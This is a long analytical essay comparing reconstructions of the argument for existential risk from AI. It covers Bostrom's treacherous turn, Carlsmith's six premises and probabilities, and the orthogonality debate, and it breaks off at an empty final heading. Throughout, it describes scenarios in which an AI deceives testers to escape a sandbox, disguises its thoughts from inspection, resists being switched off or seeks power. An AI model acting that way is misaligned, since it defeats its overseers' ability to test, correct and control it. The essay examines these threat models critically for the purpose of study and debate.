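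Bostrom argues that even if programmers try harder and give the machine a goal that sounds good, the result may be what he calls perverse instantiation, in which the machine satisfies the stated goal in a way nobody intended. In his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into grins, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The machine may understand that this is not what the programmers meant, but its goal is to do what they wrote. Modest goals may not help either. A machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might go on counting them, and building more computers to check its reasoning, for as long as there are resources to use.

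This is Bostrom's answer to the question about near misses. It is a strong answer for written goals, because a phrase that is nearly right can permit something horrible. It is less clear that a goal acquired by training would fail in the same way. Bostrom claims that people find it much easier to convince themselves they have a solution than to find one, but he does not claim that the problem is insoluble.

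### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues that developers could not rule out harmful goals by keeping a machine in a closed environment, called a sandbox, and releasing it only if it behaved well. Behaving well would help the machine get out, which is useful for almost any goal, including a harmful one. A machine that understood its situation would therefore cooperate while it was weak and act on its real goals once nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

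Bostrom illustrates the point with a story in which driverless vehicles and military drones cause some fatal accidents, engineers make the systems smarter, and the accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. When researchers finally build a machine with general intelligence, years of data and its good record in the sandbox encourage them to release it. The conclusion was true of weak systems, but it stops being true once a machine is intelligent enough to benefit from deceiving people.

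Bostrom describes two variants that are harder to detect. In the first, a machine that expects its engineers to build a successor with similar goals might accept being shut down, and even malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence. In the second, the machine isn't deceiving anyone at the time of the test. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and at first it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. It thinks of the electrodes only later, when it is more capable, so even a perfect method of reading its intentions would have found nothing wrong during the test.

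### Danaher's reconstruction

John Danaher, a legal scholar who writes about the philosophy of technology, discussed the book in a series of blog posts beginning with *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). He considers the orthogonality thesis central to the case and thinks Bostrom argues for it in much the same way in the paper and the book. His reconstruction closely follows Bostrom's one-page summary.

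1. The first superintelligence could get a decisive strategic advantage because it is first, and so be in a position to shape the future.
2. Almost any level of intelligence is consistent with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that its goals will be benevolent.
3. A superintelligence is likely to adopt certain useful sub-goals, including the open-ended acquisition of resources.
4. So the first superintelligence may have the power to shape the future, could easily have goals unlike ours, and would probably have reason to acquire resources without limit.
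5. Human beings consist of useful resources and depend on others.

Therefore the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

Line 4 is an interim conclusion, so Danaher's list has four premises. None of them concerns takeoff speed or whether anyone will build a superintelligence. The conclusion is also weak enough for many sceptics to accept. An airline pilot has the power to crash the plane and could have a reason to, but people still fly because they have good grounds for thinking a deliberate crash very unlikely.

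Danaher then considers the objection that rigorous testing would reveal a dangerous machine before its release. He notes that this objection contradicts none of the premises, and treats it as a reason to reject the conclusion. But if the argument is valid, the objection must target a premise missing from his list, roughly that nobody will detect the danger and stop the machine in time. The argument needs this premise once its conclusion changes from "could" to "probably will".

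Bostrom answers the safety-test objection with the treacherous turn. Danaher finds this plausible on the surface but worries that if a machine can always hide its goals, no amount of good behaviour could show that it is safe, and we might already have built a dangerous one. He would expect Bostrom to say that a great deal of reassuring evidence should make us discount the threat heavily, but he doesn't find this qualification in the chapter.

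Suppose that before any tests, a developer gives a machine a probability of 0.6 of being safe, 0.3 of being dangerous in a way that tests would reveal, and 0.1 of being dangerous but able to pass. If it passes, the probability that it is safe rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 0.86. More tests of the same kind would not raise it further, because both of the remaining types of machine always pass. Good behaviour is therefore evidence of safety, but only up to a limit that depends on how likely concealment was to begin with. To get past that limit, the developer needs another kind of evidence, perhaps from inspecting the machine's internal workings. Bostrom warns that a sufficiently clever machine might expect such inspection and disguise its thoughts. That is possible, but it assumes more than the ability to behave well in a test, and it is especially hard to believe of machines that are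 still weak.

### Benthall's reconstruction

Sebastian Benthall, then at Berkeley's School of Information, sets out to refute the argument in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015). He states it as a very different list of propositions.

1. A system that is intelligent enough relative to others will have a decisive strategic advantage and determine the fate of the world.
2. A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to get such an advantage.
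3. The rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
4. If a system works on its own intelligence, its optimization power will grow with its intelligence, and growth will accelerate rapidly if recalcitrance is low enough.
5. Any intelligent system will have or develop the instrumental goal of increasing its own intelligence.
6. A machine is unlikely to have goals that match human values.
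7. Recalcitrance is likely to be lower for machines than for humans, because of the physical properties of computers.

He adds two propositions. The eighth, which he thinks Bostrom accepts implicitly, is that exponential growth in intelligence amounts to an explosion and will lead to a decisive strategic advantage. The ninth, which is his own, is that becoming more intelligent in a domain partly consists in getting better at making predictions about it.

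Benthall provisionally accepts the propositions about strategic advantage, sets aside the one about human values, and concentrates on growth. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as optimization power does, the rate of growth levels off at a constant, as in the second row of the table above, and the machine keeps improving without an explosion. He says recalcitrance might well rise, because a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search harder for each new one.

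Benthall is wrong to say that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. Bostrom writes that the easiest improvements often come first and that returns then diminish, and he expects recalcitrance to rise again some time after the first brain emulations. He also argues that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately, as long as optimization power grew quickly enough. But Benthall's main point still holds. The whole forecast depends on whether optimization power outpaces recalcitrance, and Bostrom gives reasons to think it might but measures neither.

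The important question is how long a machine takes to get far ahead of its rivals, and the shape of its growth curve does not settle that. A machine that gained one unit of intelligence a day would grow linearly and still go from 1 to 100 in a little over three months, while money in a savings account at 2 percent interest grows exponentially and takes 35 years to double. Benthall's eighth proposition is therefore too strong, and so is his inference from linear growth to much less risk.

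Benthall estimates recalcitrance for one important task, prediction. He models the machine as a Bayesian reasoner, which starts with probabilities for various hypotheses (its prior) and revises them using data. It could improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting with a better prior or obtaining better data. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate or run faster than the hardware permits. It can't intelligently improve its prior without learning something from the world. Data has no such ceiling, but the machine can't collect it just by rewriting its own code. Benthall concludes that self-modification alone would not produce an intelligence explosion.

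The ceilings Benthall describes exist, but he does not estimate how far below them a human-level machine would start, so they don't show how much it could improve. His argument also applies to a machine that improves only its own software, whereas Bostrom expects projects to buy more hardware and machines to read the internet. Benthall himself says that how hard it would be to get hardware and data depends on the machine's surroundings. He calls his argument "not decisive" in substance, but still concludes that people worried about AI would do better to concentrate on policies for data access and storage.

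### One book, several arguments

Another reconstruction, an unsigned argument map titled *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* on a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology website, starts from three claims: that a superintelligence would have the means to control any resources on Earth, that intelligence does not determine final goals, and that all superintelligent systems are likely to seek as many resources as possible. A separate branch argues that superintelligence this century is a serious possibility. The map also goes beyond the case for doom to argue that people's only hope is to design a superintelligence's values, since it could probably escape confinement.

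| Part of the case | Danaher | Benthall | Argument map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of superintelligence | No premise | Through rapid self-improvement | A serious possibility this century |
| Speed of growth | No premise | The main subject | Feedback, but no rate |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The first machine could get it | An intelligence explosion would probably bring it | A superintelligence has the means to control all resources |
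| Final goals | Could be almost anything | Unlikely to match ours | Largely independent of intelligence |
| Role of instrumental convergence | A reason to take resources | A reason to self-improve | A reason to take resources |
| Treacherous turn | Reply to the safety-test objection | Absent | Absent |
| Where the reader sees weakness | Whether evidence could ever rule out concealment | Whether recalcitrance stays low | None named |

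All three readers keep some version of Bostrom's claims about power, goals and useful means, but they change how strong the claims are. On goals, Danaher says a superintelligence could have almost any, while Benthall says it is unlikely to have ours. Someone who thinks harmful goals are possible but improbable would accept Danaher's premise and reject Benthall's. On useful means, Bostrom's book makes a claim about a "broad spectrum" of agents, the map about "all" superintelligent systems, and Benthall's fifth proposition about "any" intelligent system. The later versions are easier to refute, because a single machine that stopped at a small amount of computing power would disprove the claim that every machine seeks more, but not the claim that many do.

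Bostrom's readers also differ in how they use instrumental convergence. Danaher uses it to explain why a superintelligence would take what humans need, while Benthall uses it to explain why a machine would try to become superintelligent. Bostrom uses it for both purposes, so a reader who states it only once, for one purpose, may overlook the other. Müller and Cannon compress the case furthest, to two premises, and so have to leave out even more.

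Which premise a doubt counts against also depends on the list. Suppose Benthall convinces someone that machine intelligence will grow slowly. That person will object to the fourth proposition on Benthall's list, about accelerating growth. Danaher's list has no such premise, but slow growth would probably leave the first superintelligence with close rivals, so the same person would object to premise 1, about the first machine's advantage. The same doubt therefore makes a different premise look weakest on each list, in the sense of having the lowest credence. Danaher's own worry about the treacherous turn is that he can't see what evidence would count against it, though he doesn't give it a low probability.

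*Superintelligence* restates the argument of Bostrom's 2012 paper, but makes the decisive strategic advantage the first step rather than a special case. In the preface, Bostrom says that many of the book's points are "probably wrong", though he thinks the alternatives are worse, including the view that people can safely ignore superintelligence for now. The book does not list the argument's premises. Neither does his later book *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that the arrival of superintelligence goes well and is about how people would live afterwards.

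## Carlsmith's six premises and similar chains

Unlike Bostrom, who left readers to write out his premises, Carlsmith states his own and gives each one a probability, so that people who disagree can say where. He regards his argument as a version of the same core worry, but it drops several assumptions that earlier versions relied on.

Carlsmith separates five ideas often grouped together as takeoff: that AI will move quickly from one level of capability to a much higher one, that it will do so faster than past trends would predict, that one group will end up far ahead, that a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research will make progress explosive, and that a single system will repeatedly improve itself. Progress could be fast, for example, without breaking any trend or putting one group in front. He thinks all five matter, partly because faster progress would leave people less time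 to respond, but his argument assumes none of them. Even a complete refutation of the intelligence explosion, such as Benthall attempted, would therefore contradict none of the six premises, although it might make some of them less likely.

His argument also doesn't depend on one machine dominating the world. He points out that no single person or institution rules the planet, yet chimpanzees are still powerless compared with humans. In the same way, many AI systems of similar strength could compete and bargain with one another and leave humans out. Unlike Erhardt's version, Carlsmith's doesn't assume that a dangerous system maximises a utility function. The system has to make plans in pursuit of objectives, but those objectives can be complicated, short-term, or dependent on circumstances.

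### APS systems and practical PS-alignment

An APS system has advanced capabilities, makes plans and is strategically aware. Carlsmith says the advanced capabilities can include hacking, engineering or persuasion, and may belong to many smaller systems working together. He admits that his definition includes some systems too weak to threaten anyone.

A system plans, in Carlsmith's sense, if it uses a model of the world to choose actions that promote its objectives, or does something close enough to this for people to predict its behaviour on that basis. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its words to promote some objective. Strategic awareness requires a system to understand, about as well as a person does, what would happen if it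 got more computing power or tried to stop humans from switching it off. AlphaGo fails this condition because it models only the game of Go.

Not every misaligned system threatens humanity. Carlsmith imagines an AI that manages the electricity supply for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could do serious harm, but only with the power the system already has. The system would be more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it. Carlsmith calls such behavior misaligned power-seeking (PS for short), meaning active efforts to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, because of problems with the system's objectives.

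A system is fully PS-aligned if no physically possible input would lead it to seek power in this way. It is practically PS-aligned if no input it will actually receive would lead it to do so. In the same sense, a bank clerk who would steal only from an open vault is practically honest at a bank that always keeps its vault closed. Practical alignment depends on both the system and its surroundings, so developers can improve it by changing the system's objectives, limiting its abilities, or controlling its circumstances. Carlsmith thinks practical alignment is what ultimately matters, but that a system which would seize power in some possible situation is at least a red flag.

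Carlsmith's version of instrumental convergence links misalignment in general to power-seeking. If an APS system sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, he says, we should expect by default that it will also seek power on some inputs. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce a system that never considers plans involving power, though such a system would have to keep ignoring options it could see would help. Some critics object that most people are not especially hungry for power. Carlsmith replies that most people would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is a good reply, but it also implies that how much power a system seeks will depend on how easily it can get it.

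### The six premises

All six premises concern what will happen by 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned after deployment than to build ones that would not be, but that are at least superficially attractive to deploy.
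4. Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they will cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gives the first premise 65 percent and says little about it. He relies on his own forecast, which draws on research at Open Philanthropy and on expert opinion. A study he cites by Ajeya Cotra used the human brain and trends in machine learning to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, and put the probability by 2070 above 65 percent. His main doubt is about forecasting itself. In a 2017 survey, the median expert put the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 at more than 30 percent or more than 50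 percent, depending on how the question was asked. For the full automation of labour by the same year, the figure was only 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith puts little weight on these numbers, but he thinks going below 10 percent for premise 1 would be "weirdly confident".

He gives premise 2 a credence of 80 percent, mainly because planning is useful. Much of what people want from AI, such as running a company or a series of experiments, involves choosing actions for their consequences in a complicated world. He uses "incentives" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest tables to make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would be just as happy with fireproof ones. So the premise could also be true because planning systems are the easiest to train, or because planning emerges in systems that developers built for something else.

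Carlsmith's doubt about premise 2 is that planning and strategic awareness may be less necessary than they look. People have often reasoned that because humans use some ability for a task, machines will need it too, and he thinks this reasoning has a poor record. A company might automate its chief executive's work with several specialised systems, one proposing plans, another predicting their effect on earnings, and a third predicting whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical. This counts against premise 2 only if the systems together are not an APS system, and Carlsmith notes that they could easily be one.

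Carlsmith gives premise 3, the most complicated, a probability of 40 percent. His main reason for it is that developers have only indirect control over what a trained system pursues, and he describes two ways this can go wrong. In the first, developers reward something that is only a proxy for what they want. An AI trained to complete a boat race, with rewards for hitting green blocks along the way, learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. In the second, the reward is exactly right, but the system learns to pursue something that accompanied it in training. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system rewarded for getting out may learn to look for green arrows. Developers might miss such a flaw in a very capable system, because they understand little of how it works and it may behave well during tests in order to be released.

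It doesn't follow that developers will deploy systems with such flaws. Carlsmith says that if household robots kept killing people's cats, we should expect companies to have trouble selling the robots, not large numbers of dead cats. Premise 3 therefore compares aligned systems with misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. His main doubt comes from this comparison. He is fairly confident that full PS-alignment will be very difficult, but he finds practical alignment much harder to judge. Training that penalises every visible attempt to gain power might achieve a lot, especially if developers also limit what a system can do. Deception would make a misaligned system look attractive, but a system has little reason to deceive its developers to get released unless it cares about the fairly distant future. Developers will also probably be watching for deception.

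Carlsmith's credence rises to 65 percent for premise 4, although a trillion dollars of damage sounds less likely than a technical difficulty. The figure is higher because it is conditional on premises 2 and 3, under which people badly want these systems and the dangerous ones are much easier to build. His main reason for the premise is that many organisations will be able to build them, and the less careful ones will put pressure on the rest. He imagines scientists who engineer chimpanzees more intelligent than people and reward them with food and entertainment for designing vaccines and business strategies. The chimpanzees stay in a laboratory at first, but refusing their help becomes harder and harder once a pandemic breaks out or a rival country starts using its own.

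Carlsmith doubts premise 4 mainly because people will probably see warning shots first. Weaker systems will misbehave in ways that are easy to catch, and companies and governments have strong reasons to prevent a trillion dollars in losses, which by his figures is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and somewhat more than the cost of Chernobyl. But he lists several reasons why warnings may not be enough. Penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. More capable systems will also make fewer obvious mistakes, so a fall in incidents could mean either that systems are safer or only that they are better at avoiding detection. And people can understand a danger without acting on it. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to agree about climate change by the 1980s, but emissions continued.

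Carlsmith gives premise 5 a credence of 40 percent. He goes that high because a world already so badly damaged would be in serious trouble. It would still have the technical problem, the competition and the careless developers that caused the damage. Misaligned systems could make money, copy themselves to other computers, pay or persuade people to work for them, and cooperate closely with their own copies. Some might behave well for years after their release, until other failures had weakened society enough to make an attempt to take power worthwhile.

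Carlsmith doubts premise 5 because the damage of six hurricanes is very far from the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. To get new technology or more computing power, a system might need factories and laboratories, which are slow to build and hard to hide. It would face human institutions with their own AI, and perhaps other misaligned systems with different objectives. A disaster could also change what is politically possible. Carlsmith notes that high-profile accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was sensible. A trillion-dollar failure might make premise 5 less likely by provoking a similar response, but it might also make the premise more likely by showing that earlier precautions had failed.

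He gives the last premise 95 percent and says he has not thought about it very much. His main reason is that involuntarily losing control to systems with objectives nobody chose would very probably destroy most of the future's potential value. The remaining 5 percent covers the possibility that such systems would create a good future anyway, perhaps because they were conscious and happy, or shared some human values. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, but that people should choose this knowingly rather than have it forced on them.

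### From six credences to one estimate

Multiplying the credences in order shows how quickly the probability falls.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 21% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all humans disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
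| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5 percent and stresses that it is unstable. He gets about 1 percent with low estimates for the premises and about 40 percent with high ones. His central estimate moves between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. Multiplying six probabilities makes such a wide range hard to avoid. A reader who gives every premise 50 percent gets less than 2 percent, while one who gives every premise 85 percent gets about 38 percent, even though the second reader could fairly call their disagreement with each premise modest.

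Premises 3 and 5 are the weakest on Carlsmith's list in the sense that they share the lowest credence, but other parts of the argument may have less support. Carlsmith names the idea of agentic planning, and the step from problematic objectives to power-seeking, among his top candidates for places where the argument might mislead. He worries that people may use a strong sense of "planning" when they predict that a system will seek power and a weaker one when they predict that such systems will exist. He gives no separate credence for the step to power-seeking, so a reader who doubts it has to lower their credence in premise 3 or premise 4, and the six credences don't show how much of the doubt comes from this step.

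Carlsmith describes estimates based on the six premises as lower bounds, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even if premise 2 were false and there was no strong incentive to build them. A misaligned system that nobody found attractive to deploy might escape from a laboratory, or a system that did not meet the definition of APS might still seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out catastrophes that don't involve misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving too much power to the wrong people.

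Calling the estimate a lower bound doesn't show that Carlsmith has judged this one route correctly. Someone who gives premise 5 a probability of 4 percent rather than 40 will get about half a percent from the same calculation, and may think the other routes add little. Carlsmith mentions two reasons to distrust his judgement that don't concern any particular premise: detailed pictures of the future "of this type" are generally wrong, often in ways nobody discussed, and most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it.

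In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to over 10 percent. He did not specify which premises he had changed his mind about. If he had become certain of premise 1 and left the other five alone, the product would have risen only to 7.9 percent, so he must have become more pessimistic about at least one later premise or about routes to catastrophe that the premises leave out. Several reviewers and forecasters have put their own numbers on the same six premises.

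In March 2023, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith announced a version less than half as long for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press collection published in 2025. The structure of the argument seems to have changed little. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad bases his statement of the argument on the then-forthcoming chapter and reports that the deadline is still 2070 and that each premise still depends on the ones before it. Thorstad drops these conditions when he restates the premises, so Carlsmith's credences can't be carried over directly to his list. In the conclusion of the shorter version, Carlsmith puts more weight on an image than on a number, writing that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", which they do not yet understand and may not be able to control.

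### Ngo, Dung, and the four questions

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo presents what he calls "the second species argument". Carlsmith says that, among existing analyses, Ngo's is probably the most similar to his own. Ngo makes four claims: people will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans, those systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will be misaligned with ours, and they will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

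Ngo's second claim largely overlaps with Carlsmith's premise 2, but it is about what the systems will be like, whereas Carlsmith's is about why people will want them. His fourth claim merges deployment, damage and disempowerment. Someone who expects warning shots to prompt an effective response has to object to that claim as a whole, while Carlsmith's list lets them specify whether the response will come before or after the first trillion dollars of damage. Ngo's list also has no deadline. Because he starts from systems much more intelligent than humans, he asks readers to accept more at the beginning and less at the end.

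Leonard Dung, a philosopher, goes further in this direction in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024). He argues that by 2100 it will be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, that someone will build it if they can, that some of these systems will be misaligned, and that the misaligned ones will try to disempower humanity because this would help them achieve a wide range of goals. He concludes that if they are capable of it and try, they will succeed.

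Dung includes the ability to overpower humanity, which Carlsmith examines at premise 5, in his first premise. His last step follows almost automatically only if "capable" means more than it usually does, because AI systems capable of disempowering humanity in the ordinary sense might still fail if people noticed in time or rival systems interfered. Dung stops at disempowerment, so he needs no counterpart to Carlsmith's premise 6. His later deadline makes the first premise easier to accept, but his stronger requirement about capability makes it harder.

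Bales and colleagues organise the case around their four questions about power-seeking rather than around premises. They don't ask when a catastrophe might happen, and they discuss the intelligence explosion separately, as one possible reason to expect very capable systems. They argue that people might deploy dangerous systems because some will not take the danger seriously, competition will encourage haste, and a system may appear safe until after its release. Carlsmith divides these considerations between premises 3 and 4.

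They give more prominence to two ways AI systems might get power without any single system being brilliant. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of merely capable systems could become powerful by cooperating. People might also hand over power voluntarily, for example by letting AI control military drones. Carlsmith discusses both copying and people's growing reliance on AI, but his premise 5 is only that power-seeking will grow far enough to disempower nearly everyone, and it does not distinguish power that systems take from power that people give them.

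The first of the four questions, why AI systems might seek power, depends on the assumption that they will have goals. This assumption can be easy to miss because the questions aren't broken into numbered premises, as Carlsmith's argument is. Bales and colleagues point out that instrumental convergence and orthogonality both depend on it too. They cite Eric Drexler, who argues that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind. On Carlsmith's list, this objection belongs at premise 2, where he allows a 20 percent chance that people won't have strong incentives to build planning systems.

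Bales and colleagues also describe an objection from Peter Salib that divides the versions differently. Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor, just as people may be unable to control the goals of AI. If he is right, this would seriously weaken arguments in which a machine becomes superintelligent by redesigning itself. It would weaken Carlsmith's argument much less, since the systems Carlsmith describes can seek money, computing power or influence without trying to become more intelligent.

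## Versions with only two premises

Two published versions of the argument have only two premises each. They split the argument at different points, and the debates that followed have little in common. One debate is mostly about what "intelligence" means, and the other is about how humanity might survive.

### The singularity claim and the orthogonality thesis

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon wanted to test the standard argument, so they first had to extract it from the writings of Bostrom and others. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they state it as follows.

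1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. (The singularity claim.)
2. Intelligence at any level can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis.)

Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but that a charitable reading has to give "intelligence" a different meaning in each, a fault known as equivocation. A simpler argument has the same fault. A hospital is about to appoint an excellent doctor, whom patients will trust completely. An excellent doctor can be rude to patients. So the hospital may be about to get a rude doctor whom patients trust completely. The claim about trust is plausible if excellence includes kindness, and the claim about rudeness if excellence means surgical skill. No single meaning makes both claims plausible, so together they don't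 support the conclusion.

According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" in the singularity claim means general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities and more, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching a goal that the agent takes as given. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with an army general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

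They then try giving "intelligence" the same general meaning in both premises, and they think this makes orthogonality doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, so someone brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing, and stop. A superintelligent machine should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim if intelligence is instrumental in both premises. AlphaGo and its successors already play far better than people and threaten nobody, because they model nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think of this could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude that nobody has yet produced a sound argument for existential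 risk from superintelligent AI, but add that they may be mistaken and that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

Müller and Cannon read the orthogonality thesis as denying any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's wording doesn't commit him to that, since it allows for a machine that reflects on its goal with great skill and then keeps it.

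### Whether reflection would change a machine's goal

The mathematician Olle Häggström develops this point in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises, since he can't think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Even understanding morality would help a machine predict and persuade people.

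Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, and thinks it sometimes would. But it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever goal leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be its current one. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the new goal, and offer 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

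He also answers the question about which thoughts a machine could have by distinguishing between considering a claim and concluding that it is true. A Go-playing superintelligence could consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the claim is false, other things being equal, and the machine will reject it as it would any other false claim. If the phrase means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine may well accept the claim and not care.

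In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) makes a similar argument. He begins with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, which suggests that intelligence helps people see what is right. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might know what is right, but argues that if its only final goal is something else, this knowledge will usually give it no reason to change that goal, just as a footballer who wants his team to win has no reason to start wanting the other team to win. Aaronson's example is weak evidence against this, because the scientists presumably already cared about other people and only needed their intelligence to see what that required.

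Müller and Cannon's paper contains a partial answer to Häggström. They consider the idea that one can judge a goal only by the standard of another goal, and object that people who warn about AI neither state nor defend this assumption. They think it implies that nobody could discuss whether human extinction would be bad. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts that there are objective moral truths but still argues about ethics almost every day.

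Häggström himself raises a more serious difficulty. His reply assumes that the machine has a stable final goal against which it can test every alternative, and he admits that this is somewhat circular, because the possibility of such goals is part of what he is defending. He also grants that people may not have final goals at all. If a machine's goals were as unsettled as a person's, reflection might change them.

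Häggström also describes a case in which reflection would change even a settled goal. It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Even if it did, people might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral machine might turn human bodies into something that could feel more of it.

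Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, another writer on AI risk, with an intermediate idea, that reflection might lead machines towards any of several stable goals. Developers would then have to start a machine close enough to a good goal for reflection to lead it there.

I think the distinction between understanding morality and acting on it is enough to defeat the charge of equivocation.

But Müller and Cannon do show that premise 2 has to cover machines that can question their own goals. This makes it harder to accept than the claim that a chess program will never question whether chess is worthwhile. The remaining dispute is about whether premise 2 is true, not whether the argument is valid.

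### From "can" to "risk"

Even when "intelligence" has one meaning throughout, the conclusion follows only if "risk" is meant in a very weak sense, because orthogonality is just a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" between orthogonality as a theoretical possibility and a stronger claim that makes hostile AI look more likely.

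Häggström defends the conclusion by counting any probability above zero as a risk. He argues that some risk remains as long as nobody can be certain of the Moral Realism Tall Order. This makes the conclusion easy to accept, but a risk in this sense could be far too small to worry about. To make clear that he doesn't mean a tiny probability, Häggström adds that his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10 percent, for reasons he gives in a separate book. The two premises alone can't support that figure. It requires further premises about which goals developers will give their machines, and about whether a machine with those goals would have reason to harm people. Instrumental convergence could help with the second of these, but it isn't one of the argument's premises.

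### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from a different pair of premises.

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Therefore AI systems will destroy humanity.

This argument is clearly valid, because "extremely powerful" means the same thing both times, which is having the kind of capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Its conclusion is that AI will destroy humanity, which is much stronger than Müller and Cannon's conclusion that it might. The three philosophers do not claim to have proved that conclusion. They use the argument to sort the ways it could fail, which they call survival stories. Two of the stories deny premise 1 and two deny premise 2.

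In the story Cappelen and his co-authors call technical plateau, the science turns out to be too hard for anyone to build extremely powerful AI. One reason to expect this is that intelligence may be a collection of separate abilities that can't all grow together into superintelligence. They reply that even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough.

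In the cultural plateau scenario, people ban the research that would make AI extremely powerful. The main obstacle is a race among developers, in which whoever continues may gain enormously while everyone shares the danger. An accident might persuade people to stop, but it would have to be huge, and the likely accidents are small. The record is mixed, since the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and there is no general ban on polluting devices.

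This story implies that safety work could make a catastrophe more likely by preventing a smaller disaster. In the paper's example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The three philosophers suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to use accidents and near misses to build support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

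In the alignment story, extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us. They needn't be benevolent, since a machine interested only in obscure mathematics might leave people alone. But it would still need resources that people want, and it might resist human control. Companies will also train AI workers to serve some people's interests against others'. And if a machine were so indifferent to us that it flew off into space, its developers would go back to work on one they could use.

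In the oversight story, some AI systems have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them. However, safeguards usually depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. AI could help improve the safeguards, but new capabilities would sometimes appear before anyone had learned to control them.

Cappelen and colleagues count humanity as destroyed if it dies out, if its population falls drastically for thousands of years, or if people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count it as destroyed if AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their personal lives. In Carlsmith's argument, however, losing political control in this way could well count as disempowerment, which he thinks would almost certainly be a catastrophe.

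### A horizon of a few thousand years

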